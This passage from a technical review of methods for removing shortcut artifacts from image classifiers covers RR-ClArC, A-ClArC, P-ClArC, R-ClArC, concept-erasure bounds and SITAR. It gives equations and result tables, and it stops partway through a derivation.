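RR-ClArC leaves the activations as they are and changes the loss. With $L_{\text{class}}$ for the ordinary classification loss and $\mathbf h$ for the CAV, the head minimizes the average over the training images of

$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla_{\mathbf a}\tilde f(\mathbf a(\mathbf x))\cdot\mathbf h\big)^2 .$$

The expression in parentheses is the sensitivity that the TCAV score uses. It is the rate at which the output changes when one moves the activations slightly along the CAV:

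$$\nabla_{\mathbf a}\tilde f(\mathbf a)\cdot\mathbf h=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{\tilde f(\mathbf a+\epsilon\mathbf h)-\tilde f(\mathbf a)}{\epsilon}.$$

Squaring it makes positive and negative responses count equally, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much they count compared with classification errors.

Each training step begins with a forward pass through the network. The program then works backward from the output to the chosen layer to get the gradient, multiplies it by the CAV and squares the result. It adds this square to the loss as a penalty and updates the head's weights. As in A-ClArC, the layers up to the chosen one stay frozen.

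This is the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues moved into latent space, with one CAV in place of a mask for every image.

For a linear head, the gradient is the weight vector $\mathbf w$, so the penalty is $\lambda(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h)^2$, which doesn't depend on how confident the head is. The image of B that scored −4 instead of −6 added almost nothing to the classification loss, but a sensitivity of 2 gives a penalty of $4\lambda$ for this image and every other one.

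We can apply this to the example in which half of A has the artifact. Let $w_2$ be the artifact's weight in logistic regression and $L(w_2)$ the average classification loss on the original data. RR-ClArC minimizes $L(w_2)+\lambda w_2^2$. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

$$w_2=-\frac{L'(w_2)}{2\lambda}.$$

Only artifact images contribute to $L'$. They make up a quarter of the data, and each contributes less than 1 before averaging, so $w_2$ must be below $0.125/\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, this bound is already much lower than the 1.1 left by random augmentation, and with $\lambda=10$ it is 0.0125. The weight never reaches zero because RR-ClArC trains on the original data, in which the artifact predicts A perfectly. The penalty has to counteract this effect throughout training.

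A network with several classes has several outputs, and adding up their sensitivities can hide the problem. If the artifact raises the score for "horse" by 2 and lowers the score for "car" by 2, the sum is zero although the artifact strongly favors "horse". Dreyer and colleagues therefore multiply each class's output by a random sign, $m_k=\pm1$, chosen anew for each image. If $s_k$ is the sensitivity of class $k$, the average penalty is proportional to

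$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_k m_k s_k\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_k s_k^2 ,$$

because the products of different classes cancel out on average. In the example, this gives 8 instead of 0. One can also set $m_k$ to zero for all classes but one, which restricts the correction to that class.

Random signs worked slightly better than plain addition in tests on VGG-16. The researchers also tried replacing the scores with log probabilities, as in the pixel penalty. This strongly improved accuracy on clean X-rays but did not remove the reliance on ImageNet's timestamps, so they kept the scores.

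### A flat gradient at the training images

The penalty has a blind spot of its own, because it measures the slope only at the activations in the training set. How much an artifact of full strength changes the output depends on the slopes along the whole path:

$$\tilde f(\mathbf a+\mathbf h)-\tilde f(\mathbf a)=\int_0^1\nabla_{\mathbf a}\tilde f(\mathbf a+u\,\mathbf h)\cdot\mathbf h\;du .$$

Suppose the training images lie at $u=0$ and $u=1$. A head could be flat at both points and rise steeply between them, so that the artifact adds 3 to the score while the penalty is exactly zero. The table compares this step with the bump described earlier.

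| Shape of the response | Effect on the score at $u$ = 0, 0.5, 1 | Slope at $u$ = 0 and 1 | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | 0, 1, 0 | 2 and −2 | Gradient penalty |
| Step | 0, 1.5, 3 | 0 and 0 | Random augmentation |

The step is the more worrying shape because a head with this shape can still benefit from the artifact in training. A pure step is probably rare, though. Real artifacts vary in strength, so the training images are spread out along the CAV, and the head would have to be flat at all of them. Combining the two methods could rule out both shapes, but Dreyer and colleagues tested them only separately.

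### Results on four datasets

Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on three networks and four datasets: the brightened X-rays (Bone Age), the skin photographs with hidden messages (ISIC), the ImageNet photographs with timestamps and the CelebA portraits with collars. They trained every network, including the uncorrected ones, for ten more passes through the training data, so additional training alone can't explain the gains. All the latent methods used signal-CAVs. The table shows the TCAV score, ideally 0.5, and accuracy on images with the artifact.

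| Network and dataset | Biased accuracy: uncorrected | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC | TCAV: uncorrected | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Bone Age | 49.8% | 69.0% | 77.7% | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| VGG-16, ISIC | 34.9% | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 43.5% | 60.9% | 62.6% | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16, CelebA | 82.8% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
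| ResNet-18, Bone Age | 46.3% | 57.4% | 74.2% | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 56.8% | 65.0% | 71.2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 52.9% | 63.3% | 64.0% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 58.3% | 62.9% | 75.3% | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Bone Age | 44.3% | 54.2% | 70.3% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC | 62.9% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
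| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 53.2% | 69.9% | 70.8% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CelebA | 58.3% | 60.6% | 77.6% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Biased accuracy was higher with the penalty than with augmentation in all twelve cases. On average, augmentation raised it by 11 points and the penalty by almost 19. Accuracy on clean images changed little in most cases but fell by four to six points in a few.

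The penalty also reduced the average size of the sensitivity further. After augmentation, the median over the twelve cases was about half of the original sensitivity, and the lowest was 12%, for ResNet-18 on the X-rays. After the penalty, the median was about 4%.

The size of the sensitivity also helps in interpreting the TCAV scores. For ResNet-18 on the skin photographs, augmentation reduced the sensitivity from 8.19 to 1.83, in the researchers' units, even though the TCAV score hardly moved, from 1.00 to 0.98. The model still responded in the same direction for almost every image, but much less strongly. With the penalty, the sensitivity fell to 0.11, although the TCAV score of 0.76 was still far from ideal.

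These internal measures favor RR-ClArC because they test along the same CAV that the penalty uses. The biased accuracies are better evidence, but several of the differences are small. For EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet, the penalty reached 70.8% and augmentation 69.9%, with standard errors of about 0.6 points each. The results were also close for the other two ImageNet comparisons and for VGG-16 on the portraits. The standard errors on the X-rays and skin photographs are about as large as the number of test images alone would produce, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs.

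The penalty also reduced sensitivity least on ImageNet, where between 12% and 31% of it remained. Besides putting timestamps on half of the pictures of tench, a kind of fish, the researchers put them on 0.1% of the pictures from all classes and changed those labels to "tench". This made the networks rely more on the timestamp, but it also made the timestamp more like a deliberate backdoor than an ordinary artifact.

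RR-ClArC's advantage over other methods also varied. It tied with P-ClArC at 62.6% for VGG-16 on ImageNet and led by only 0.3 points on the X-rays. On the portraits, it beat the pixel penalty by at most two points on every network.

Dreyer and colleagues tuned their own method more than they tuned A-ClArC. For each network and dataset, they tried 22 values of $\lambda$ and chose the best on validation images, but they list no comparable setting for A-ClArC. A different rate $p$ might have improved augmentation, particularly since adding the artifact to every image gives the head so little to learn from. The differences of 12 to 17 points on X-rays and portraits seem too large for tuning alone to explain, but those of one or two points could easily disappear with equal tuning.

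Some results also suggest that the penalty can leave some reliance on the artifact that the sensitivity doesn't measure. For VGG-16 on the skin photographs, the sensitivity fell by 97% and the TCAV score was almost ideal, at 0.49. Yet the network correctly classified only 57.0% of images with the hidden message, compared with 74.3% of those without it. Part of this gap may come from detail lost when the message overwrote the three lowest bits of the pixel values. The rest presumably comes from parts of the artifact that the CAV doesn't capture, or from changes too large for the gradient to predict.

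Similarly, EfficientNet-B0's sensitivity to collars fell to 0.00, but the share of the heatmap on the collar fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%. Heatmaps alone are weak evidence, but accuracy also remained 14 points lower on people with collars than on the clean test set.

### How strong to make the penalty, and what it costs

As $\lambda$ increases, biased accuracy rises to a peak and then falls. On VGG-16, the heatmaps placed the least weight on the artifact near that peak. Beyond it, the heatmaps for X-rays and skin photographs no longer highlighted anything sensible.

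There are at least two reasons to expect a decline. If the CAV contains part of a useful feature, a strong penalty removes the response to that feature too. The head can also lower the penalty by shrinking all its scores instead of becoming more selective. A very strong penalty can therefore push the scores toward zero and leave little to separate the classes. Penalizing the cosine between the gradient and the CAV would prevent this, because a cosine doesn't depend on scale. Dreyer and colleagues tried that and found no significant advantage, so shrinking was probably not a serious problem at the penalty strengths they chose.

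The right $\lambda$ is hard to guess, and one can't copy it from another network. On the X-rays, the best value was $10^8$ for VGG-16 and $5\cdot10^{11}$ for EfficientNet-B0. The value also depends on how the CAV is scaled. Doubling the length of the CAV quadruples the penalty, so $\lambda$ must be a quarter as large to have the same effect. The strength of the penalty also affects how long to train. Weak penalties needed more than one pass to take full effect, strong ones needed only one, and very strong ones reduced accuracy further with every additional pass.

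Computing the penalty takes extra time, but the additional backward step involves only the head. For VGG-16, training took about 20% longer on average, ranging from 2% on the X-rays to 67% on the portraits. Ordinary training handled roughly 670 portraits per second but only 110 X-rays, so loading the images probably took most of the time on the X-rays. The portraits may therefore give a better idea of the extra computation.

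### Later tests

In 2025, Bender and colleagues used RR-ClArC as a baseline for their own method and said it was, to the best of their knowledge, the state of the art. Two other studies from 2025 and 2026 tested it on new data, but neither compared it with A-ClArC.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty, which Pahde had helped develop, on medical images. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to skin photographs, a timestamp to pictures from inside the digestive tract, and extra brightness to chest X-rays. With RR-ClArC, a ResNet-50 classified 76%, 96% and 79% of the biased images correctly. A version of P-ClArC that removes the artifact only from images that seem to contain it reached 60%, 92% and 76%.

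The results for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, were much worse. After the penalty, its TCAV score was the ideal 0.5, but its accuracy on biased images was only 31%, 42% and 31%, about the same as with P-ClArC. VGG-16 also behaved poorly on the skin photographs despite a nearly perfect score. The score ignores the size of the sensitivity, so it can't show whether the penalty failed to flatten the response or flattened it along the wrong direction.

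Concept directions can also be used to encourage a network to rely on the right reasons, rather than to penalize it for relying on a wrong one. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) adds a loss term that aligns a network's internal representations with clinically meaningful concepts. To obtain the directions, the researchers paste patches that show a concept, such as a type of lesion, onto healthy images. Nobody has to identify the artifact, but someone has to know which concepts matter and supply examples of them.

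Delzer and Bender, who were not involved in developing RR-ClArC, tested it on nine small datasets. With correct artifact labels, its average-group accuracy was higher than P-ClArC's on eight of them. The largest difference was on portraits with watermarks of varying opacity, where the uncorrected network reached 59.4%, P-ClArC 65.6% and RR-ClArC 80.5%. The exception was a set of tissue images from two hospitals whose pictures differ in color. P-ClArC raised accuracy there from 75.4% to 81.5%, while RR-ClArC lowered it slightly to 75.1%.

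They think RR-ClArC did better because it changes the head's behavior, whereas P-ClArC changes only the activations the head receives. But they found the penalty hard to use. Small changes in the settings could change the results drastically, and settings that worked on one version of a dataset could fail on another version with the same artifact. They searched values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to $10^7$, the largest of which was still a tenth of the smallest value Dreyer and colleagues had chosen for the X-rays. Each pass took 10% to 100% longer than in ordinary training, depending on the depth of the layer. Some networks needed more than 200 passes, while P-ClArC never needed more than 25.

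## Damage to useful features and to other classes

Corrections along a CAV affect everything that lies in its direction, including useful features. Suppose a horse classifier relies on the hurdles in pictures of riding tournaments. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues point out that suppressing the direction for hurdles also affects the related direction for stripes, which helps to tell zebras from horses. The artifact and the useful feature are entangled, meaning that they share part of a direction in latent space. A correction can also do harm without entanglement. If stripes were the artifact for horses, removing them from every image would make the network worse at recognizing zebras.

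### How overlap leads to errors

Entanglement does harm even when the CAV is exactly right. Let $\mathbf u$ be the artifact's direction and $\mathbf w$ the direction of a useful feature, both of length 1, with cosine $\rho$. An image has activations $\mathbf a=s\,\mathbf w+t\,\mathbf u$, where $s$ is the strength of the useful feature and $t$ that of the artifact. P-ClArC replaces the component along $\mathbf u$ with that of its artifact-free reference point, in which the useful feature has strength $\bar s$. If the head measures the useful feature by computing $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf a$, it now gets

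$$\mathbf w\cdot h(\mathbf a)=(1-\rho^2)\,s+\rho^2\,\bar s .$$

The artifact's strength $t$ has disappeared, as intended, but the reference point's signal has also replaced a share $\rho^2$ of the image's own signal.

Suppose the useful feature has strength 3 in class A and 1 in class B, the boundary is at 2, and the reference point comes from class A. Class A stays at 3, while class B moves to $1+2\rho^2$. This is 1.18 for a cosine $\rho$ of 0.3 and 1.72 for 0.6, so typical images of B remain on the correct side. At a cosine of 0.8 it is 2.28, and the head assigns them all to A. The same correction can therefore be harmless in one network but push a whole class over the boundary in another. A reference point averaged over both classes would be safer here, because class B would reach the boundary only if the directions were identical.

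P-ClArC assumes that artifact-free images don't vary along the CAV, but Bareeva and colleagues found that they vary considerably in ResNet-18. In skin photographs, pale skin and white patches, which may matter for a diagnosis, also activated the direction for light reflections. In an EfficientNet-B0 trained on computer-generated birds with ten background objects as artifacts, the cosine similarity between an object's CAV and the average direction of a bird class ranged from −0.80 to 0.90.

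### What the corrections cost

Dreyer and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images in all twelve of their comparisons. The table lists the six in which at least one latent method lost three points or more. In the other six, no latent method lost more than 2.5 points.

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, skin photographs | 84.2% | 19.7% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
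| VGG-16, portraits | 93.7% | 56.6% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-18, skin photographs | 81.8% | 60.8% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0, X-rays | 78.2% | 65.2% | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, portraits | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-18, X-rays | 75.1% | 75.0% | 74.8% | 71.1% |

Averaged over all twelve comparisons, P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by 11.4 points, A-ClArC by 1.7 and RR-ClArC by 1.8. P-ClArC changed clean accuracy by about a point or less in eight cases and lowered it by 13 to 65 points in the other four, as one would expect from a threshold. In three of those four, it also lowered accuracy on images with the artifact. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on skin photographs with the artifact fell from 62.9% to 29.6%, so the correction failed even on the images it was meant to help. Misaligned CAVs may account for part of this damage.

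The losses from the other two methods are smaller and less certain. RR-ClArC lost 4.6 points on the portraits, which is hard to distinguish from chance because each accuracy has a standard error of two to three points. But its loss on the skin photographs is more than five times the standard error, and A-ClArC lost even more there.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to the affected class. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues added a pattern to some of the training images of one class, then corrected the network using 20 clean images. On CIFAR-10, P-ClArC lowered overall accuracy from 94.0% to 88.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean images of the affected class from 94.4% to 16.9%. A-ClArC lowered accuracy on those images to 76.8%. On ImageNet, accuracy on the affected class fell from 81.3% to 8.3% with P-ClArC and to 75.7%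 with A-ClArC, while overall accuracy fell by only about two points with either method.

After P-ClArC on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the affected class was about 17% both with and without the pattern. Because accuracy was so low in both cases, the difference of only 0.2 points does not indicate success. Yang and colleagues were comparing ClArC with their own method and estimated the direction from only 20 images, so their numbers may overstate the usual damage.

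### Why retraining limits the damage

Much of the difference arises because P-ClArC usually leaves the head unchanged. In the example with a cosine of 0.8, the two classes end up at 3 and 2.28, which are still distinct but on the same side of the old boundary. A retrained head could separate them again by moving the boundary to 2.64, as long as the noise is small.

*Reactive Model Correction* illustrates the same problem with points in three dimensions. Class 1 is centered at $(0,8,0)$ and class 2 at $(6,1,1)$. Two artifacts move some class 1 points to around $(1,8,8)$ and $(1,1,8)$. Removing both artifact directions leaves only one dimension in which points can differ. With exact directions and class 1 as the reference, the center of class 2 moves to about $(5.8,\,8,\,-0.7)$, which matches class 1 in the second coordinate. In the paper's experiment, P-ClArC moved many class 2 points across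 the trained network's decision boundary. But the centers are still 5.8 apart, and the standard deviations around them are only 1 and 1.3, so a new head could separate the classes almost perfectly.

Many projections remove the same direction but change the rest of the representation differently. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that all of these projections lead to the same predictions if one then fits a new linear head with no penalty on large weights and the best fit is unique. This is because an invertible linear map converts the output of one projection into that of another. The choice of projection generally matters when the head keeps its old weights, which is how people normally use P-ClArC, or when retraining includes a penalty on large weights.

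Another advantage of A-ClArC is that the head receives the full useful signal at test time. Retraining may have reduced the head's reliance on that signal, but the classification loss discourages reducing it more than necessary. In RR-ClArC, the same loss works against the penalty.

### When another class needs the feature

Timestamps in pictures led ImageNet networks to predict "tench". To test whether correcting this harms other classes, Dreyer and colleagues inserted a timestamp into clean pictures and selected the 20 classes whose scores rose the most. For VGG-16 these included "digital clock", "scoreboard", "menu" and "web site", where digits or writing are a legitimate clue. Correcting the network with A-ClArC or P-ClArC clearly lowered its accuracy on clean pictures of the selected classes. RR-ClArC did not when its penalty applied only to the score for "tench", but applying the penalty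 to every class caused damage similar to that from the other two methods.

A-ClArC can't make this distinction because its module adds the timestamp to every class, so the head also learns not to treat timestamp-like features as evidence of a digital clock.

The 20 classes also include "bathing cap" and "nematode", which have no obvious connection with writing. Their scores may have risen because the timestamp's direction overlaps with something else. If so, the experiment combines both kinds of harm. P-ClArC raised accuracy on the selected classes for ResNet-18, which was an exception. Dreyer and colleagues explain that P-ClArC can also raise the component along the CAV in images where it is below average.

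Limiting the penalty to one class leaves a loophole, because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores. Suppose a timestamp raises the "tench" score by 2 and doesn't affect the others. Retraining could produce a head in which the timestamp doesn't affect the "tench" score but lowers all the others by 2. The penalty would then be zero, but every prediction would stay the same. Ruling this out requires checking how the timestamp changes the differences between the "tench" score and the others.

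### Correcting only when a condition holds

Bareeva and colleagues try to contain the damage by applying P-ClArC only to images that seem to need it. Their method, Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), first classifies an image in the normal way and checks a condition for each known artifact. If no condition holds, the prediction stands. Otherwise the method removes the directions of the artifacts concerned and runs the head again. The researchers list five possible conditions:

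- the network predicts a class associated with the artifact
- a detector finds the artifact in the image
- an attribution method indicates that the artifact contributed to the prediction
- the image belongs to a group for which the network is known to use a bad strategy
- an expert inspects the explanation and requests a correction

They tested the first two conditions, separately and together. Their detector is an SVM that uses the activations of the same layer. SVMs are better suited to detection than to estimating the artifact's direction.

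In one experiment with computer-generated birds, ten kinds of background object appeared only in images of class 0, one of ten classes. P-ClArC removed the directions for all ten objects from every image, and accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 3.6% for ResNet-18, from 91.8% to 4.6% for VGG-16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% for EfficientNet-B0. R-ClArC with both conditions reached 93.3%, 91.8% and 83.4% on the same three networks.

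With P-ClArC, ResNet-18 seems to have assigned every bird to class 0. The birds with one of the objects all belong to that class, and the network classified all of them correctly but got nearly all the others wrong. This fits the formula above, because the reference point came from class 0 and the projection therefore gave every bird the component typical of that class. The same explanation doesn't work for EfficientNet-B0, which got all the birds with the objects wrong and apparently assigned every bird to some other class.

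High clean accuracy doesn't show that R-ClArC works, since a method that does nothing also preserves it. In a second experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor by adding a green box to a third of the training pictures of one class and relabeling them as the other class. With both conditions, R-ClArC raised ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 97.6%. Accuracy on pictures with the box didn't change for VGG-16 (27.3%) or EfficientNet-B0 (6.1%).

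Even R-ClArC's success with ResNet-18 may have come only from detecting the box and then applying a projection that always leads to class 0. When P-ClArC corrected every image, the network's results again matched those of a classifier that assigns every bird to class 0, and the test pictures with the box all seem to show class 0. If this explanation is right, R-ClArC would misclassify a picture of a bird of the other class with a green box.

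The skin photographs are a more realistic test. The researchers corrected for bandages, skin markings and reflections, three artifacts that occur naturally in the data. They measured accuracy on clean photographs and on a test set in which they had pasted a reflection onto every photograph.

| Method | Clean: ResNet-18 | Clean: VGG-16 | Clean: EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection: ResNet-18 | Reflection: VGG-16 | Reflection: EfficientNet-B0 |
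|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 83.3% | 79.5% | 85.3% | 50.1% | 20.1% | 57.9% |
| P-ClArC | 61.0% | 63.8% | 51.5% | 45.1% | 56.8% | 51.7% |
| R-ClArC, predicted class | 83.3% | 78.2% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 47.7% | 65.7% |
| R-ClArC, detected artifact | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 46.2% | 27.6% | 59.8% |
| R-ClArC, both conditions | 83.0% | 79.2% | 84.4% | 50.3% | 27.4% | 63.0% |

P-ClArC did more harm than the accuracies show. On clean photographs, it reduced EfficientNet-B0's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 82.0% to 8.5%. This score is averaged over the eight diagnoses, and a classifier that gave every photograph the most common diagnosis would score the same.

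R-ClArC avoided most of this damage, but its success depends on the condition that triggers the correction. The detectors were right for 92% to 100% of the photographs held out from their training. But when R-ClArC used the detector alone, VGG-16 reached only 27.6% accuracy on photographs with pasted reflections, compared with 56.8% when P-ClArC corrected every image. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such gaps to conditions that failed to trigger the correction. They trained the detectors on real artifacts, so the pasted reflections may have looked too different to be detected. The condition based on the predicted class did better on these photographs for all three networks, but it lowered EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy by almost seven points.

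If the artifact is rare, even a good detector can also make more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 photographs show a bandage, and the detector is right 95% of the time both for photographs with a bandage and for those without. It will flag 19 photographs that have a bandage and 49 that don't. Most of the 68 corrections are then unnecessary, though P-ClArC would have altered all 980 photographs without a bandage.

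R-ClArC also doesn't protect images that have the artifact, because the projection still removes useful features from them. On photographs with real artifacts, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 58.9% when both conditions applied. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 56 photographs, so the difference would be 14 photographs, which is still a large loss. A patient whose photograph includes a bandage would get the less accurate classifier. Delzer and Bender left R-ClArC out of their independent tests because they considered it too recent.

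### Whether a linear edit can separate the two

Any linear edit that removes an artifact also changes an overlapping feature unless the edit is chosen to preserve that feature. Suppose the artifact's direction is $(0.6,0.8)$ and the useful feature's is $(1,0)$, so their cosine is 0.6. P-ClArC turns the useful feature into $(0.64,-0.48)$, and a head that reads the first coordinate loses 36% of it. The oblique projection $(a_1,a_2)\mapsto(a_1-0.75\,a_2,\;0)$ also sends the artifact to zero but leaves the useful feature unchanged.

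The cost of this is that the map stretches other vectors. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, not Deleted*, prove that any linear map $P$ that removes one direction and preserves another satisfies

$$\|P\|\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

where $\|P\|$ is the largest factor by which $P$ stretches any vector. The bound is 1.25 in the example, 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. If noise or some third feature lies in the stretched direction, the map amplifies it. When the two directions lie on the same axis, no linear map can remove one and keep the other.

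Samanta and colleagues studied this extreme case in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions on one axis. Removing B's direction made B undetectable and raised the mean squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.046. Always reporting A as absent would give an error of about 0.041, so the edit destroyed A as well. LEACE, an erasure method that changes activations as little as possible, did little better, with an error of 0.044. But when the researchers left the activations alone and trained the output layer to suppress B, the error for A stayed at 0.020. The output layer is nonlinear, so it can respond differently to opposite directions on the same axis. This result supports correcting the output layer rather than the activations, though findings from such a small network may apply only loosely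 to image classifiers.

Features can end up sharing an axis without anyone arranging it. In runs that trained the whole network, A and B ended up nearly opposite 5% of the time if they occurred independently, and 48% of the time at the strongest setting of a control that kept them from occurring together. The control also changed how often each feature occurred, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the increase. The result is still relevant to artifacts, because an artifact confined to one class never occurs with features found only in other classes.

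General methods for erasing a concept also have a different goal from artifact correction. They make it impossible for a linear classifier to tell from the activations whether the concept is present. In the earlier example of the tagged horses, the tagged and untagged averages differ by $\mathbf h+0.56\,\mathbf c$, where $\mathbf h$ is the tag's effect and $\mathbf c$ the difference between horses and everything else. Linear erasure with a projection $P$ requires $P(\mathbf h+0.56\,\mathbf c)=0$, and therefore

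$$P\mathbf h=-0.56\,P\mathbf c .$$

Adding a tag would then move a picture away from the horses, so a head that still recognizes horses would count the tag as evidence against a horse. Correction only requires that adding a tag has no effect, that is, $P\mathbf h=0$. This is another reason to estimate the direction within a single class, even though the activations will still contain some information about the tag.

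Holstege and colleagues propose SPLICE, an oblique projection that erases a concept while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. In text classification with a retrained head, it gave higher overall and worst-group accuracy than other erasure methods when the concept and the label were strongly correlated. The evidence on images is much thinner. The researchers removed smiling directly from the pixels of 10,000 celebrity portraits, chosen so that smiling and wearing glasses were strongly correlated. SPLICE emphasized the area around the eyes, which helps a classifier recognize glasses, but the researchers only compared the images visually and did not test a corrected network. They also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, which may limit its use for corrections at a convolutional layer.

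One alternative to a single linear edit is to change each activation vector in small steps, guided by a classifier that predicts the unwanted concept. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) does this, and restricts each step to directions in which the activations of natural inputs vary, to preserve other information. In tests on text and on 40 portrait attributes in the activations of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, its best version set a new state of the art for nonlinear erasure. But erasing more of a concept can also erase more of whatever predicts it, including the class.

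Even a well-chosen direction may hold only for some images. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tested whether a concept has the same direction in images that look very different. In networks trained on labeled images, like the classifiers in the ClArC experiments, directions worked within one kind of image but did not carry over to others. CLIP-like networks had more consistent directions, and newer image encoders are increasingly consistent. A direction estimated from one class may therefore transfer better to other classes in these newer networks, but it can still overlap with a feature those classes need.

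## Adding targeted noise when no artifact labels exist

ClArC needs artifact labels and some images of the affected class without the artifact. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) proposes SITAR (Shortcut Invariance via Targeted Anisotropic Regularization), a form of latent augmentation for datasets that lack one or both. SITAR adds random noise to the latent features that correlate most strongly with the class label, and trains the classifier to give the same answer with and without the noise. The idea is that these features probably represent the artifact. This is a bold guess, since useful features should correlate with the label too.

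### From images to noisy axes

SITAR gets its latent features from a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. In the variational kind, the encoder produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each number, and the decoder receives a random value $z_j$ drawn from that normal distribution. Each number is one axis of the latent space. Training minimizes

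$$L_{\text{VAE}}=\text{reconstruction error}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\boldsymbol\mu,\boldsymbol\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the encoder's distributions are from independent standard normal ones. A weight $\beta$ above 1 is meant to encourage disentanglement, so that each axis represents one property of the image, such as color or slant.

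SITAR then scores each axis by its correlation with the class label $y$, ignoring the sign, and adds noise in proportion to the score:

$$v_j=|\mathrm{corr}(\mu_j,y)|,\qquad \bar z_j=z_j+\alpha\,v_j\,e_j,\qquad e_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the overall strength of the noise. At $\alpha=1$, an axis with a score of 0.72 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.72, while an axis with a score of 0.1 hardly changes.

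A small classifier $f$ turns the latent values into class scores. It trains together with the autoencoder on the total loss

$$L=L_{\text{VAE}}+\ell\big(f(\bar{\mathbf z}),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f(\mathbf z)-f(\bar{\mathbf z})\big\|^2 .$$

The prediction term, $\ell(f(\bar{\mathbf z}),y)$, is the usual classification loss on the noisy values. The consistency term penalizes any difference between the class scores with and without noise. At test time, the classifier receives the means $\boldsymbol\mu$ without noise.

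Unlike ClArC, SITAR doesn't freeze the encoder. If training moves the artifact to another axis, the noise moves with it, because SITAR recomputes the scores for every batch. But the encoder can weaken the noise by stretching an axis. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so an axis that becomes twice as wide gets the same noise as before, and the classifier needs only half the slope along it to make the same predictions. The KL term discourages this, because a very wide axis no longer resembles a standard normal distribution.

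Pal and colleagues checked the scores on ColorMNIST, a two-class version of the colored digits. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong. The digits are red or green, and the color matches the label in 90% of the training images. In an autoencoder trained without labels, one axis scored about 0.72, well above the rest. Moving along it changed the color of the rebuilt digit and largely preserved its shape. On the CelebA portraits, with hair color as the label, moving along the highest-scoring axis mainly changed the person's apparent gender.

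### Small noise as a penalty on the gradient

The paper's theorem explains what the noise does to the classifier. Let $\Delta_j=\alpha v_je_j$ be the noise on axis $j$, and let the vector $\mathbf J_j$ contain the slopes of all the class scores along that axis. If the noise is small, the scores change by about $\sum_j\mathbf J_j\Delta_j$. The noise on different axes is independent and has mean zero, so the cross terms vanish when we square this change and take the average:

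$$\mathbb E\big\|f(\bar{\mathbf z})-f(\mathbf z)\big\|^2\approx\alpha^2\sum_j v_j^2\,\|\mathbf J_j\|^2 .$$

The consistency term therefore acts much like the gradient penalty in RR-ClArC, but it applies to every axis in proportion to that axis's squared score instead of along one CAV.

For the prediction term, let $h(\mathbf z)=\ell(f(\mathbf z),y)$ and expand it to second order. The first-order part vanishes because the noise has mean zero, which leaves

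$$\mathbb E\,h(\bar{\mathbf z})\approx h(\mathbf z)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j v_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2h}{\partial z_j^2}.$$

The loss depends on $z_j$ only through the class scores $f_c$. If $g_c$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $f_c$, and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial^2h}{\partial z_j^2}=\mathbf J_j^\top H\,\mathbf J_j+\sum_c g_c\,\frac{\partial^2f_c}{\partial z_j^2}.$$

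Adding the two results, we get the loss that the classifier effectively minimizes:

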